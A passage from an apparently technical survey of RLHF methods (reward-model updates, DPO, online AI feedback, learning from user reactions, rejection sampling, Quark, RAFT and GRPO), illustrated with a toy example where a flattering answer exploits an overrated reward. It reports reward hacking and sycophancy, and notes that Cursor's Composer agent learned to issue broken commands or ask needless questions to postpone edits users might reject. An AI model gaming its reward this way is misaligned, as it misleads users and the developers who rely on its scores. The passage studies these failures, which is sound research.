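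The label is right on average as long as the policy really is improving. In the example, the average true score rises from 0.45 to 0.49 at β = 2, so newer responses are slightly better, but it falls to 0.14 at β = 0.5. The method therefore works best before overoptimization starts and gives the wrong labels when a correction matters most. Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited rounds could lead to overoptimization, and they stop if the new policy doesn't beat the old one on at least 60% of test prompts. But they score wins with the current reward model, so the policy could pass this test by writing more of whatever the reward model overrates.

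They also use the reward model to filter the labels. If it scores the older response higher by more than one standard deviation, they drop the pair as a probable error. This removes wrong labels when the reward model is accurate, but when it is inaccurate, the filter removes correct labels that would improve it. In the example, the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores is 0.58, so the filter would drop every pair in which the newer response was A and the older one was C, which are the only pairs that would have taught the reward model to prefer A to C.

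### Checking responses against known answers

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains policies to solve maths problems with known answers. It updates the reward model with labels that depend partly on those answers, which come from outside the models. The reward model takes the problem, the known answer and the policy's response as input, and scores whether the response is correct.

After the policy writes a group of responses to a problem, the method makes one new comparison for the reward model:

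1. A program called Math-Verify compares each final answer with the known one.
2. The method picks a response that the program accepts as the good example.
3. Another language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, which becomes the bad example.
4. The program checks the rewritten version, and the language model tries again if the answer still passes.

The policy trains on the reward model's scores, and the reward model trains on these comparisons in the same step.

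The researchers don't use rejected responses as the bad examples because the program rejects too many good ones. In a test on labelled answers, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct responses, or 63%, mostly because it couldn't read answers in unusual formats. Because a rejected response may still be correct, the check in step 4 is weaker than the one in step 2, although false rejections are less likely in step 4 because the rewriting model has been told to produce a wrong answer.

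Hong and colleagues report that the updates reduced reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores for wrong answers, and slightly improved average accuracy, by 0.54%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. One possible limit is that the bad examples are deliberate errors generated by another model, which may not resemble the policy's own high-scoring mistakes.

Known answers still provide an important guarantee that self-training and voting among the policy's responses cannot. If the Great Wall question came with the answer "not visible from the Moon", a program that could read the responses would accept A and reject C, no matter how often the policy wrote C or how highly the reward model scored it.

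The method can learn from a problem only if the policy writes at least one response that passes. If the policy writes C, a failing response, 73% of the time, there is an 8% chance that all eight responses in a group will be C. If it writes C 99% of the time, the chance is 92%, so the method usually has no good example to learn from and skips the problem. Developers could avoid this by storing correct responses from earlier in training.

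Comparing outputs with a known answer also misses much of what people care about. A, B and D all reach the right conclusion, so the comparison can't show whether people prefer A to the padded B, or whether they mind the invented quotation in D. RLHF is most useful for qualities like these, which are hard to check with a program.

R2M, a method from 2026, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes text. These could help the reward model detect that the policy has changed, but they contain no new human judgements, so they can't show whether people like the change.

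Developers who use any of these methods without known answers could still ask people to check a sample of the labels. The best methods in Lang and colleagues' test agreed with the simulated annotator 59% of the time. If a method's labels agreed with people at that rate, 400 human comparisons would estimate the rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish the labels from random guesses. Repeating the check after each round would show whether the labels were getting worse.

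## Training the policy directly on human judgements

The methods described so far keep a reward model between the labels and the policy. In 2020, soon after the Reddit summarisation project came out, one critic asked whether developers needed it. People's objections to a text are often about particular words. If a response calls Paris the capital of Canada, the labeller wants a lower probability for "Canada" at that point, and a language model already outputs next-token probabilities. The pipeline instead reduces the objection to a choice between whole responses, trains a reward model to predict such choices, and then uses reinforcement learning to work out which tokens to change. The critic suggested asking people to mark good and bad tokens, then raising or lowering their probabilities directly.

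One person replied that developers would still need a rule for turning the marks into changes in probability, and that the proposal was close to reinforcement learning with a separate reward for every token. Another replied that he had tried the pipeline on music and the reward model had missed the subtle qualities he cared about. He suspected that the model had learned too little from each label, in which case a bigger one might make the pipeline work.

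Marking tokens works better for a wrong name than for padding, because the padded answer B in the Great Wall example may not contain a single bad word. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the policy directly on comparisons of whole responses, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

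Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the earlier formula for the policy that RLHF settles on, with Z(x) as the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Z is about 4.15 when β is 0.5 and the true scores are 1 for the plain answer A, 0 for B and −1 for the flattering answer C. Nobody can calculate Z for a real policy, because it is a sum with a term for every possible response.

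Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

So any policy implies a set of scores. In the example, the correct policy raises A from 0.50 to 0.89. The first term is then 0.29 and the second is 0.71, which add up to A's score of 1.

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so Z cancels. If w is the response that the labeller chose and l is the other one, the usual loss for a comparison becomes

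loss = −log σ( β × ln( π(w | x) / ρ(w | x) ) − β × ln( π(l | x) / ρ(l | x) ) )

To calculate this, the training program needs only the probability of each labelled response under the policy and under the reference model. The policy doesn't generate any responses during training, so there are no rollouts to score, store or drop.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the policy can represent. Under mild assumptions, every reward function that the Bradley-Terry model allows matches the reward implied by some policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

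### What a label on A and B leaves open

Each label pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the other response down. The strength of the push is β times the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the response the labeller rejected. If labellers prefer A to B by 73% to 27%, the opposing pushes balance once A's implied score is 1 point higher than B's, the same gap as for the reward model.

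Without the weighting, training keeps lowering the probability of the rejected response just as strongly, however unlikely that response has become. Rafailov and colleagues found that training this way could make the language model degenerate.

Now suppose that every label compares A with B, and that 73% favour A. With β at 0.5, the loss is lowest when A is about 8.2 times as likely as B, compared with 1.1 times at the start. Many policies meet that condition:

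| A | B | C | Average loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The labels now train the policy, but they determine only the ratio of A's probability to B's. The row that training ends up in depends on how the policy's weights connect the three responses. If the policy stores one adjustable number per response, as in the earlier toy version, the labels raise A's number, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. C's probability then falls from 5% to about 3%. If the starting policy had written A 10% of the time and B 85%, the same labels would have raised C from 5% to about 8%, although no labeller had seen C.

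A real dataset would include some comparisons with C, but none with a response that the starting policy almost never writes, such as D with its invented quotation. The reward model's training data has the same gap, but in ordinary RLHF the policy would write D during training and the reward model would score it, perhaps wrongly. With DPO, the developer would have no chance to notice D before testing the finished policy.

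DPO can also make both labelled responses less likely, because its loss falls as long as the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) mentions this drop in both probabilities as a known failure. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives it as a reason why such training can become unstable, since the lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset.

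Cen and colleagues propose an extra term for training on a fixed dataset. In one version, it penalises the policy for making the starting policy's usual responses less likely. In the example, a small penalty would leave A 8.2 times as likely as B and hold C at 5%, which selects the first row of the table. This is a cautious default that uses no information about C, so it would hold C at 5% even if C were an excellent answer.

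Matrenok and colleagues propose a method that gives each response its own target. It replaces the response's score with a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Because quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Z has a known value and the method doesn't need a second response to cancel it. With β at 0.1, a response that beats everything the reference model writes should become ten times as likely, and a median one about a fifteenth as likely. In the three-response example, targets for A and B would also fix C, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but a real policy can divide the remainder among countless other responses. The method also needs a numerical score for each response, so tasks such as chat again require a reward model.

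### The first tests of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews, where the policy had to continue a review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the true scores. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO had the highest true score at every KL divergence. It did better than PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores themselves, so PPO's disadvantage here can't have come from a faulty reward model and must have come from optimizing the same objective less well.

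On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Both methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, people preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so DPO's lead is probably real but could be small.

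When the researchers tested the same policies on news articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. The PPO policy had trained on additional unlabeled Reddit posts, which evidently didn't help it summarize news.

The comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data is weaker because it used a stand-in for PPO. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the 2.8-billion-parameter base model they had started their own training from, so they instead had a reward model choose the best of 128 responses to each question. DPO did about as well with only one response per question.

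DPO's training data in these experiments was off-policy. A different supervised model had written the Reddit summaries, and an unknown language model had written the dialogue responses. Rafailov and colleagues dealt with the second case by fine-tuning their own model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the data, but the policy still gets no feedback on its own outputs during training. *BPO* (2024) bases its method on this objection, that training on a fixed dataset prevents the model from getting feedback on what it generates.

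### Judging what the policy writes now

Nothing in the DPO loss requires an old dataset. Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the loss to new pairs at every step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. Another language model reads both and picks the better one.
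3. The policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss or a similar one.

If flattery has become common, the new pairs include plenty of it. A judge that has learned that the wall isn't visible from the Moon can then mark C down before it becomes even more common. The judge is a language model, because asking people at every step would cost far too much. Its labels for the policy's new outputs replace human ones, so if it rates flattering answers higher, the policy will learn to flatter.

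Later papers criticise other parts of the design. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) objects that asking the judge only to choose between two responses makes poor use of it, since it could score each one, and that the loss came from methods designed for fixed datasets. In the usual online method, a more recent version of the policy writes the responses, but the KL penalty still measures the distance from the frozen reference model. BPO measures the distance from that more recent version instead. Ackermann and colleagues made a similar change when they moved the reference at each round.

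Cen and colleagues point out that online AI feedback doesn't explore. The pairs come from responses the policy already tends to write, so a good response that it rarely produces will rarely get a label. For online training, they reverse the sign of their extra term, which pushes the policy away from its usual responses so that the judge labels more of the unusual ones. They prove guarantees for both versions, but only for reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, which are much simpler than neural networks.

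### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Developers can also keep the reward model and train it jointly with the policy. The standard pipeline uses human demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then doesn't use them again, although a person's own answer is evidence about what people like. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use both kinds of data to train the reward model. Their method is called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), and it chooses the reward model's parameters θ to maximize

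w × (log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π_θ) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons under r_θ)

where π_θ is the best policy for the reward model r_θ, given a KL penalty, and w sets how much the demonstrations count. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current reward model and improving the reward model's fit to the human data. If w is 0, the reward model no longer depends on the policy, and the method reduces to ordinary RLHF. With other choices, it reduces to methods like DPO.

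Demonstrations can lower the score of an answer that nobody has compared with anything, which comparisons of A and B can't do. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2, so that the policy writes A 54% of the time, B 7% and C 40%. A person then answers the Great Wall question by writing A. To make this demonstration more likely, training has to raise A's score relative to everything else the policy writes. The formula for the best policy gives pushes on the scores in proportion to 0.46 for A, −0.07 for B and −0.40 for C, so C gets most of the downward push.

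The policy's current outputs help to train the reward model here without anyone labelling them. The more often the policy writes something that people didn't demonstrate, the more that output's score falls. The method would also lower the score of a well-written paraphrase of A, a mistake that the comparisons have to correct. Joint training also takes more computing, since the policy has to be updated as the reward model changes.

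Li and colleagues report that AIHF beats existing methods by large margins on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of human data is scarce or poor. One would expect the largest benefit there, because a developer with a few thousand good demonstrations but very few comparisons gets little from a reward model trained on the comparisons alone.

### Does the reward model help?

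DPO's early results suggested that developers could do without a separate reward model. Yet the companies that train the most capable models have mostly kept using one, and several later comparisons found that training on fresh responses works better than DPO on a fixed dataset. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why.

The result is puzzling. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, a reward model's scores can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and they may contain less. If the aim is to use all the information in those comparisons, training the policy on them directly should work at least as well.

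In an idealised case where the reward model and the policy can represent the same scoring functions and training always finds the exact optimum, Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy, regardless of the amount of data. In the Great Wall example, a reward model fitted to the labels on A and B scores them 1 point apart, and reinforcement learning then makes A 8.2 times as likely as B. DPO reaches the same ratio in one step.

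They then tested the two routes on Reddit summaries, using Pythia language models. Earlier comparisons had often used DPO for one route and PPO for the other, so a difference in results could have come from the optimizer. Here both routes used the DPO loss, with the same settings, starting model and human comparisons. In the direct route, the policy trained on the human comparisons. In the two-stage route, a separate reward model trained on those comparisons first. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

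With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the lead stayed about the same when both routes had only a fraction of the human data. A policy already trained with ordinary DPO also improved after a round of two-stage training, with no new human labels.

The researchers checked several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
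|---|---|---|
| The two-stage policy trained for longer | Give both the same number of updates | The lead remained |
| Fresh samples make it easier to limit how far the policy moves | Use the same limit in both routes | The lead remained |
| Extra responses make a good policy easier to find, even if they add no information | Nearly triple the number of posts for the policy to summarise | Almost no further gain |
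| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Use only the supervised model's summaries, with GPT-4o's labels | A two-stage round still improved the DPO policy |
| Separate reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | Compare them with the scores that a policy implies | They did, and they judged familiar ones better too |

The fourth test is less favourable to the two-stage route than the table suggests. When the labelled pairs came from the supervised model, two-stage training from that model did only about as well as DPO. It did better only in the extra round after DPO, when the policy was generating responses that differed from the labelled ones. This suggests that much of the original lead came from training on responses closer to the policy's own, although Swamy and colleagues don't accept that as a full explanation.

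The separate reward model and the policy started from the same network and trained on the same labels, so why would one predict people's choices better than the other, as the last row shows?

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a response is simpler than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is simpler than solving it. A neural network tends to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even if it is large enough to represent both. The comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good reward model but too few to train a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the reward model, which takes computation but no more labels.

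In the Great Wall example, the reward model scores C from the finished answer. The policy instead has to learn the right probability for the word "What" at the start of "What a sharp observation", which depends on every way the response could continue and how good each continuation would be. In DPO, the policy has to learn this from labels on a few finished responses.

On this view, the two-stage route helps by narrowing the search to policies that score well under some fairly simple reward model. DPO can end at any policy that fits the labels, including policies that no simple reward model would score highly.

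If this is right, the lead should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. The researchers tried two such tasks. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and a two-stage round after DPO raised the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In the second, the "preferences" came from ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how much of a person's summary appears in the same order in the policy's summary. Judging by this formula requires knowing the person's summary, and a policy that knew it could just copy it. Two-stage training gave no improvement on this task, but another pass of ordinary DPO gave a small one, so the policy could still improve.

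Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. A policy that writes two-word summaries can't move as far from its training data. And a reward model that isn't given the person's summary will probably predict ROUGE-L badly, so training on its scores should fail regardless of why such training works elsewhere. The size of the reward model provides more direct evidence. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. That would be surprising if judging a summary were as complicated as writing one.

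The experiments cover one kind of task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues say the other explanations may still contribute. They predict that the two-stage method would have a larger advantage on tasks that need planning over many steps, which they didn't test, and no advantage with unlimited labels.

Their results don't contradict the early DPO results, because Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with one particular use of PPO. A two-stage method can lose to DPO because its optimizer works badly, even if its reward model is useful. Someone choosing between the two has to weigh a gain of perhaps 10 points from the two-stage method against a more complicated training run. The gain will probably be smaller if the labelled responses already come from the policy.

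The form of the feedback also matters. Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems, scoring each program by the share of tests it passed. Their method, which uses these scores, raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO, which required converting the scores into preferences, reached 30.2%. REBEL, which uses differences between scores, reached only 26.1%, so keeping the scores didn't guarantee a better result.

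### Labels from the people who use the model

All these methods need someone to judge the policy's responses. Once a product has enough users, the developer can treat their reactions as the judgements. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. According to Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025), Cursor used these reactions to train the Tab model by reinforcement learning, and often released new versions to collect more reactions.

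Cursor used policy gradient methods to make its Tab model less likely to produce suggestions that programmers didn't want. It preferred to change the model itself, which already had a detailed internal representation of the code, rather than train a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had such a filter. It was a small model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and it hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

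With a simple reward, such training can teach a model when to suggest nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only if p is above 25%. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Cursor's training aimed for a target probability of this kind, and releasing a new version and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours.

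Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. So the gain came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

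This arrangement avoids two of the losses described at the start, because human judgements train the policy directly and are about what the current policy writes. It works for Tab because the suggestions are short and a great many users react to them immediately. The policy still needs new data after each change, so the speed of the cycle matters. Users also can't react to a suggestion that the model didn't show. If the model wrongly learns to show nothing in some situation, it stops getting the reactions that would correct the mistake.

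Longer tasks make reactions harder to interpret. Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code over many steps, and released a new version every five hours. As daily.dev summarises Cursor's account, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The agent also learned to avoid bad scores. It sometimes issued broken commands, or asked unnecessary questions to put off an edit that the user might reject.

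Many products record only positive reactions. A user who copies a chatbot's answer probably liked it, but many people read a good answer without copying it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two resulting problems for a reward model: the data contain no definite negative examples, and some kinds of response attract more reactions than others, regardless of quality.

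Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its casual replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like but only one in twenty of the casual replies they like. Out of 100 of each, the developer sees 30 copied factual answers and 3 copied casual replies. If the reward model treats every uncopied response as disliked, it will score factual answers far too high compared with casual replies.

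The proposed correction, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each response, that the user liked it and that the user would react to a response they liked. It uses these to calculate the probability that an uncopied response was good, which in this example is 43% for a factual answer (0.30/0.70) and 59% for a casual reply (0.57/0.97). Each uncopied response then counts partly as a positive example and partly as a negative one.

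The correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but they are hard to estimate. If users copied 30 of 100 answers, they could have liked 60 and copied half of them, or liked 40 and copied three-quarters. Telling these cases apart requires something more, such as a sample of direct ratings or an assumption about how people behave. Wang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better policies, but they simulated the copying on datasets with known ratings, and real users may behave less predictably.

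Even a perfect record of what users liked would sometimes be the wrong thing to train on. The person who asks about the Great Wall already believes it is visible from the Moon. If 60% of such people would approve of C and 40% of A, training on their reactions would make the policy more flattering, and collecting more reactions would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. A paid labeller told to check the facts would choose A. Developers who use reactions from the public therefore still need some judgements from people with the time and instructions to check what the policy wrote.

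## Fine-tuning the policy on its own best-scored outputs

Developers can also treat the policy's best rollouts as if they were demonstrations. This method is called rejection sampling, and each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes n responses to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The developers keep the response with the highest score and drop the others.
4. They fine-tune the policy on the kept responses, just as they would on answers written by people.

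The next round then starts from the fine-tuned policy. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert presents rejection sampling as a natural step before full RLHF because it uses the reward model without reinforcement learning.

The rollouts now become a stored, labelled dataset, but the labels come from the reward model and add no new human judgement.

Fine-tuning makes old responses easier to use. Unlike the policy gradient, it doesn't need importance weights, because its target, the mix of responses that the developers kept, stays fixed as the policy changes. Developers can therefore go through the data more than once, or train a different model on it.

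### Best of 4 and best of 16

In the Great Wall example, the reward model scores the flattering answer C at 2, the plain answer A at 1 and the padded answer B at 0, while C's true score is −1. The kept response is C if at least one of the n responses is C, and B only if all of them are:

share of C = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

share of B = 0.45ⁿ

The rest are A.

| Responses per prompt | A | B | C | Average learned score | Average true score |
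|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.56 | −0.12 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.96 | −0.92 |

Choosing the best of 4 responses removes nearly all the padding, which improves the output more than the extra flattery harms it. By the best of 16, there is no padding left to remove, and C makes up 56% of the kept responses.

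Keeping n small doesn't help for long if the developers repeat the process. Suppose n is 4 and the policy learns to reproduce the kept responses in their exact proportions. Each of its responses is then already the best of 4, so choosing the best of 4 again is the same as choosing the best of 16 from the original policy. A third round is the same as choosing the best of 64. Real fine-tuning reproduces the proportions less exactly, but repeating it still has an effect similar to increasing n.

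Collecting new human comparisons between rounds can prevent this. After one round of best-of-4, about 29% of pairs from the new policy would compare A with C, up from 5% at the start. If those labels lowered C's score to −1, the next round would keep A more than 99% of the time.

### Early tests with learned reward models

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) tested this loop on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model matched people's preferences on 75% of held-out comparisons. Each round used 2,048 prompts. With 32 responses to each prompt, the policy generated 65,536 responses and was trained on 2,048 of them.

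The final RAFT policy had an average score of 2.29, compared with 2.08 for a PPO policy and 0.77 for the supervised model they both started from. These are the reward model's own scores, so they can't reveal overoptimization. On 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and the PPO policy's 14 times. Against another PPO policy with a weaker KL penalty, the result was 44 to 32 in RAFT's favor, a difference that could be due to chance.

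The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers used PPO to train only a small set of added weights but used RAFT to train the whole model. They didn't have enough memory for full PPO training, which has to hold the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function in memory at the same time. RAFT can load one model at a time, because it finishes generating and scoring before it starts fine-tuning.

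Increasing n, the number of responses per prompt, raised the final score slowly. Runs with 8, 16 and 32 responses reached final scores of 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33. Dong and colleagues show that the possible gain from choosing the best of n responses grows no faster than the square root of log n, so they repeat the loop instead of relying on one round with a very large n.

Separating generation from training has two other advantages. Developers can read the kept responses before training on them. In the example, a sample of 50 best-of-16 responses would contain about 28 flattering ones. Developers can also use the kept responses to train another model. A 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model scored 0.74 after training on the LLaMA model's kept responses, but only 0.21 after training on its own.

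*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) also uses a learned reward model. The method keeps the best of a batch of responses (16, for example), takes one training step and then generates again. It adds a KL penalty that averages over the starting model's responses instead of the current policy's, as is usual, so the penalty is large if the policy stops producing responses the starting model often wrote. In the example, a policy that always writes C has a KL divergence of 3.00 when averaged over its own responses, but an infinite one when averaged over the starting model's.

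The researchers tried many training settings in 100 runs. The loss diverged in 37% of the PPO runs and none of the SuperHF runs, while the reward rose in 15% of the PPO runs and 85% of the SuperHF runs. They used one modified open-source version of PPO, so these figures may reflect how hard PPO is to set up more than how well it can work. GPT-4 rated the two methods' final models about equally, and SuperHF took longer to train.

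### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta used rejection sampling on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that people compared about 1.4 million pairs of responses in 14 weekly batches. As the comparisons arrived, the team trained better reward models and five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 they used only rejection sampling, and after that they ran PPO on the model produced by each round of rejection sampling.

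Before each new version, the team collected comparisons on the latest models' responses, much as Bai and colleagues did in their weekly rounds. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated responses for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on those responses.

At first, each version trained only on samples from the version before it. Most abilities kept improving, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but give no figures.

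They also don't explain why the rhymes got worse. One possibility is that rhyme had little effect on the reward model's scores, so the selected poems rhymed no better than the rejected ones. Small losses could then build up, because each version of the policy was trained on the previous version's poems.

Keeping old samples is also risky because the developers selected them using earlier reward models. In the Great Wall example, 19% of the responses kept in the first best-of-4 round are C. If later comparisons correct the reward model, the developers can rescore the kept responses and delete the Cs. If they stored all four responses to each prompt, they can instead use the new scores to select again from each group, and 94% of the groups contain an A (1 − 0.5⁴).

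Training also changed the best temperature for sampling, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely when it is raised. When the team sampled 10 to 100 responses per prompt from the trained model, the highest-scoring ones came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, probably because training had made the model's responses less varied.

Meta continued to use the method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It usually sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from its best recent model and used the reward model to select one for the fine-tuning data. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar step for reasoning models after reinforcement learning has finished. Developers filter a large number of the model's responses and mix them with other data, often to make a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

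### Marking poor outputs instead of dropping them

Choosing the best of 16 responses leaves 15 unused, though the policy could also learn about quality from those. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) keeps every output in a growing pool. After each round, it sorts the pool by score, divides it into five equal groups and puts a marker for the group in front of each prompt. The policy trains on all five groups, so it learns to write good or bad outputs depending on the marker. The top group's marker is then used to get good ones.

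If the scores are wrong, the policy learns to associate the top marker with the wrong responses. In the Great Wall example, a pool of 100 responses from the starting policy contains 5 Cs, 50 As and 45 Bs, so the top 20 are 5 Cs and 15 As. A policy that learned this perfectly would write C 25% of the time when given the top marker. After 100 of those responses are added to the pool, the top 40 are 30 Cs and 10 As, and C's share rises to 75%. Quark's KL penalty would slow this rise.

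The full pool makes such a mistake easier to undo. If the developers correct the reward model and rescore the pool, the flattering responses (every C) move to the bottom group, and the policy then learns from them as examples of poor answers.

In the main Quark experiment, Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored text from GPT-2. None of the experiments used a reward model trained on comparisons. Before training, there was a 52% chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. Quark reduced this to 3.5% and PPO to 4.4%. When people compared the two methods' outputs, they judged each method's output to be the less toxic one 12% of the time.

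Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a poor output and a good one into the same training text, each introduced by a word such as "Bad" or "Good". The model learns to predict the outputs but not the words that introduce them, and the poor output is in its context while it learns to write the good one. To stop the model from copying, the researchers hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens. After training, they prompt it with "Good" alone.

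Both the outputs and the human judgements came from existing datasets. The experiments therefore show how to use poor outputs, but not how well the method works on a policy's own rollouts. The researchers asked 75 labellers to compare summaries:

| Compared with | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Other method preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 45% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on good outputs only | 44% | 28% |
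| Fine-tuning with each output marked separately | 42% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning that also makes bad outputs less likely | 62% | 21% |
| Base model | 58% | 20% |

The remaining judgements were ties. The method that only lowered the probability of bad outputs did about as badly as the base model, so bad outputs seem more useful as examples marked as bad than as something to push the policy away from.

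### What wrong answers add when a program can check

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared rejection sampling with reinforcement learning on maths problems with known answers, which don't need a learned reward model. In each round, the policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. RAFT, the rejection sampling method, trained only on the right answers. The new RAFT++ added PPO's clipped importance weights, because each batch is used for several updates.

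The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| Method | Answers it learns from | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Right only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Right only | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Right and wrong | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Right and wrong | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Right and wrong | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a percentage point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it.

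Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to falling entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. RAFT++ lost entropy much faster than GRPO, so it found fewer new ways to solve problems. This may be partly because RAFT++ keeps training on problems the policy already gets right. When all four answers to a problem are correct, GRPO learns nothing from them, but RAFT++ trains on all four, which makes them more likely at the expense of other correct answers that the policy happened not to write.

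Raising the clipping limit can also preserve variety, without training on wrong answers. When RAFT++ could raise a token's probability by up to 28% before clipping, instead of 20%, entropy stayed higher and the policy did better later in training.

Training on some of the wrong answers did harm. Plain REINFORCE gave each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1, so when all four answers to a problem were wrong, training made all of them less likely without giving the policy a better answer to learn from. Leaving out these problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. Also leaving out problems where all four answers were right brought it level with GRPO, at 56.4% and 28.5%.

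The researchers conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it doesn't train on problems where every answer is wrong. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives every answer an advantage of zero when all of them are wrong, but REINFORCE didn't improve when they added only that step.

Errors by the checking program are another reason to be cautious about training on wrong answers. If the program rejects a correct answer because of its format, as Math-Verify often did in Hong and colleagues' test, RAFT only loses a training example, whereas REINFORCE trains the policy not to write that answer.

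### Learning again from selected parts of old rollouts

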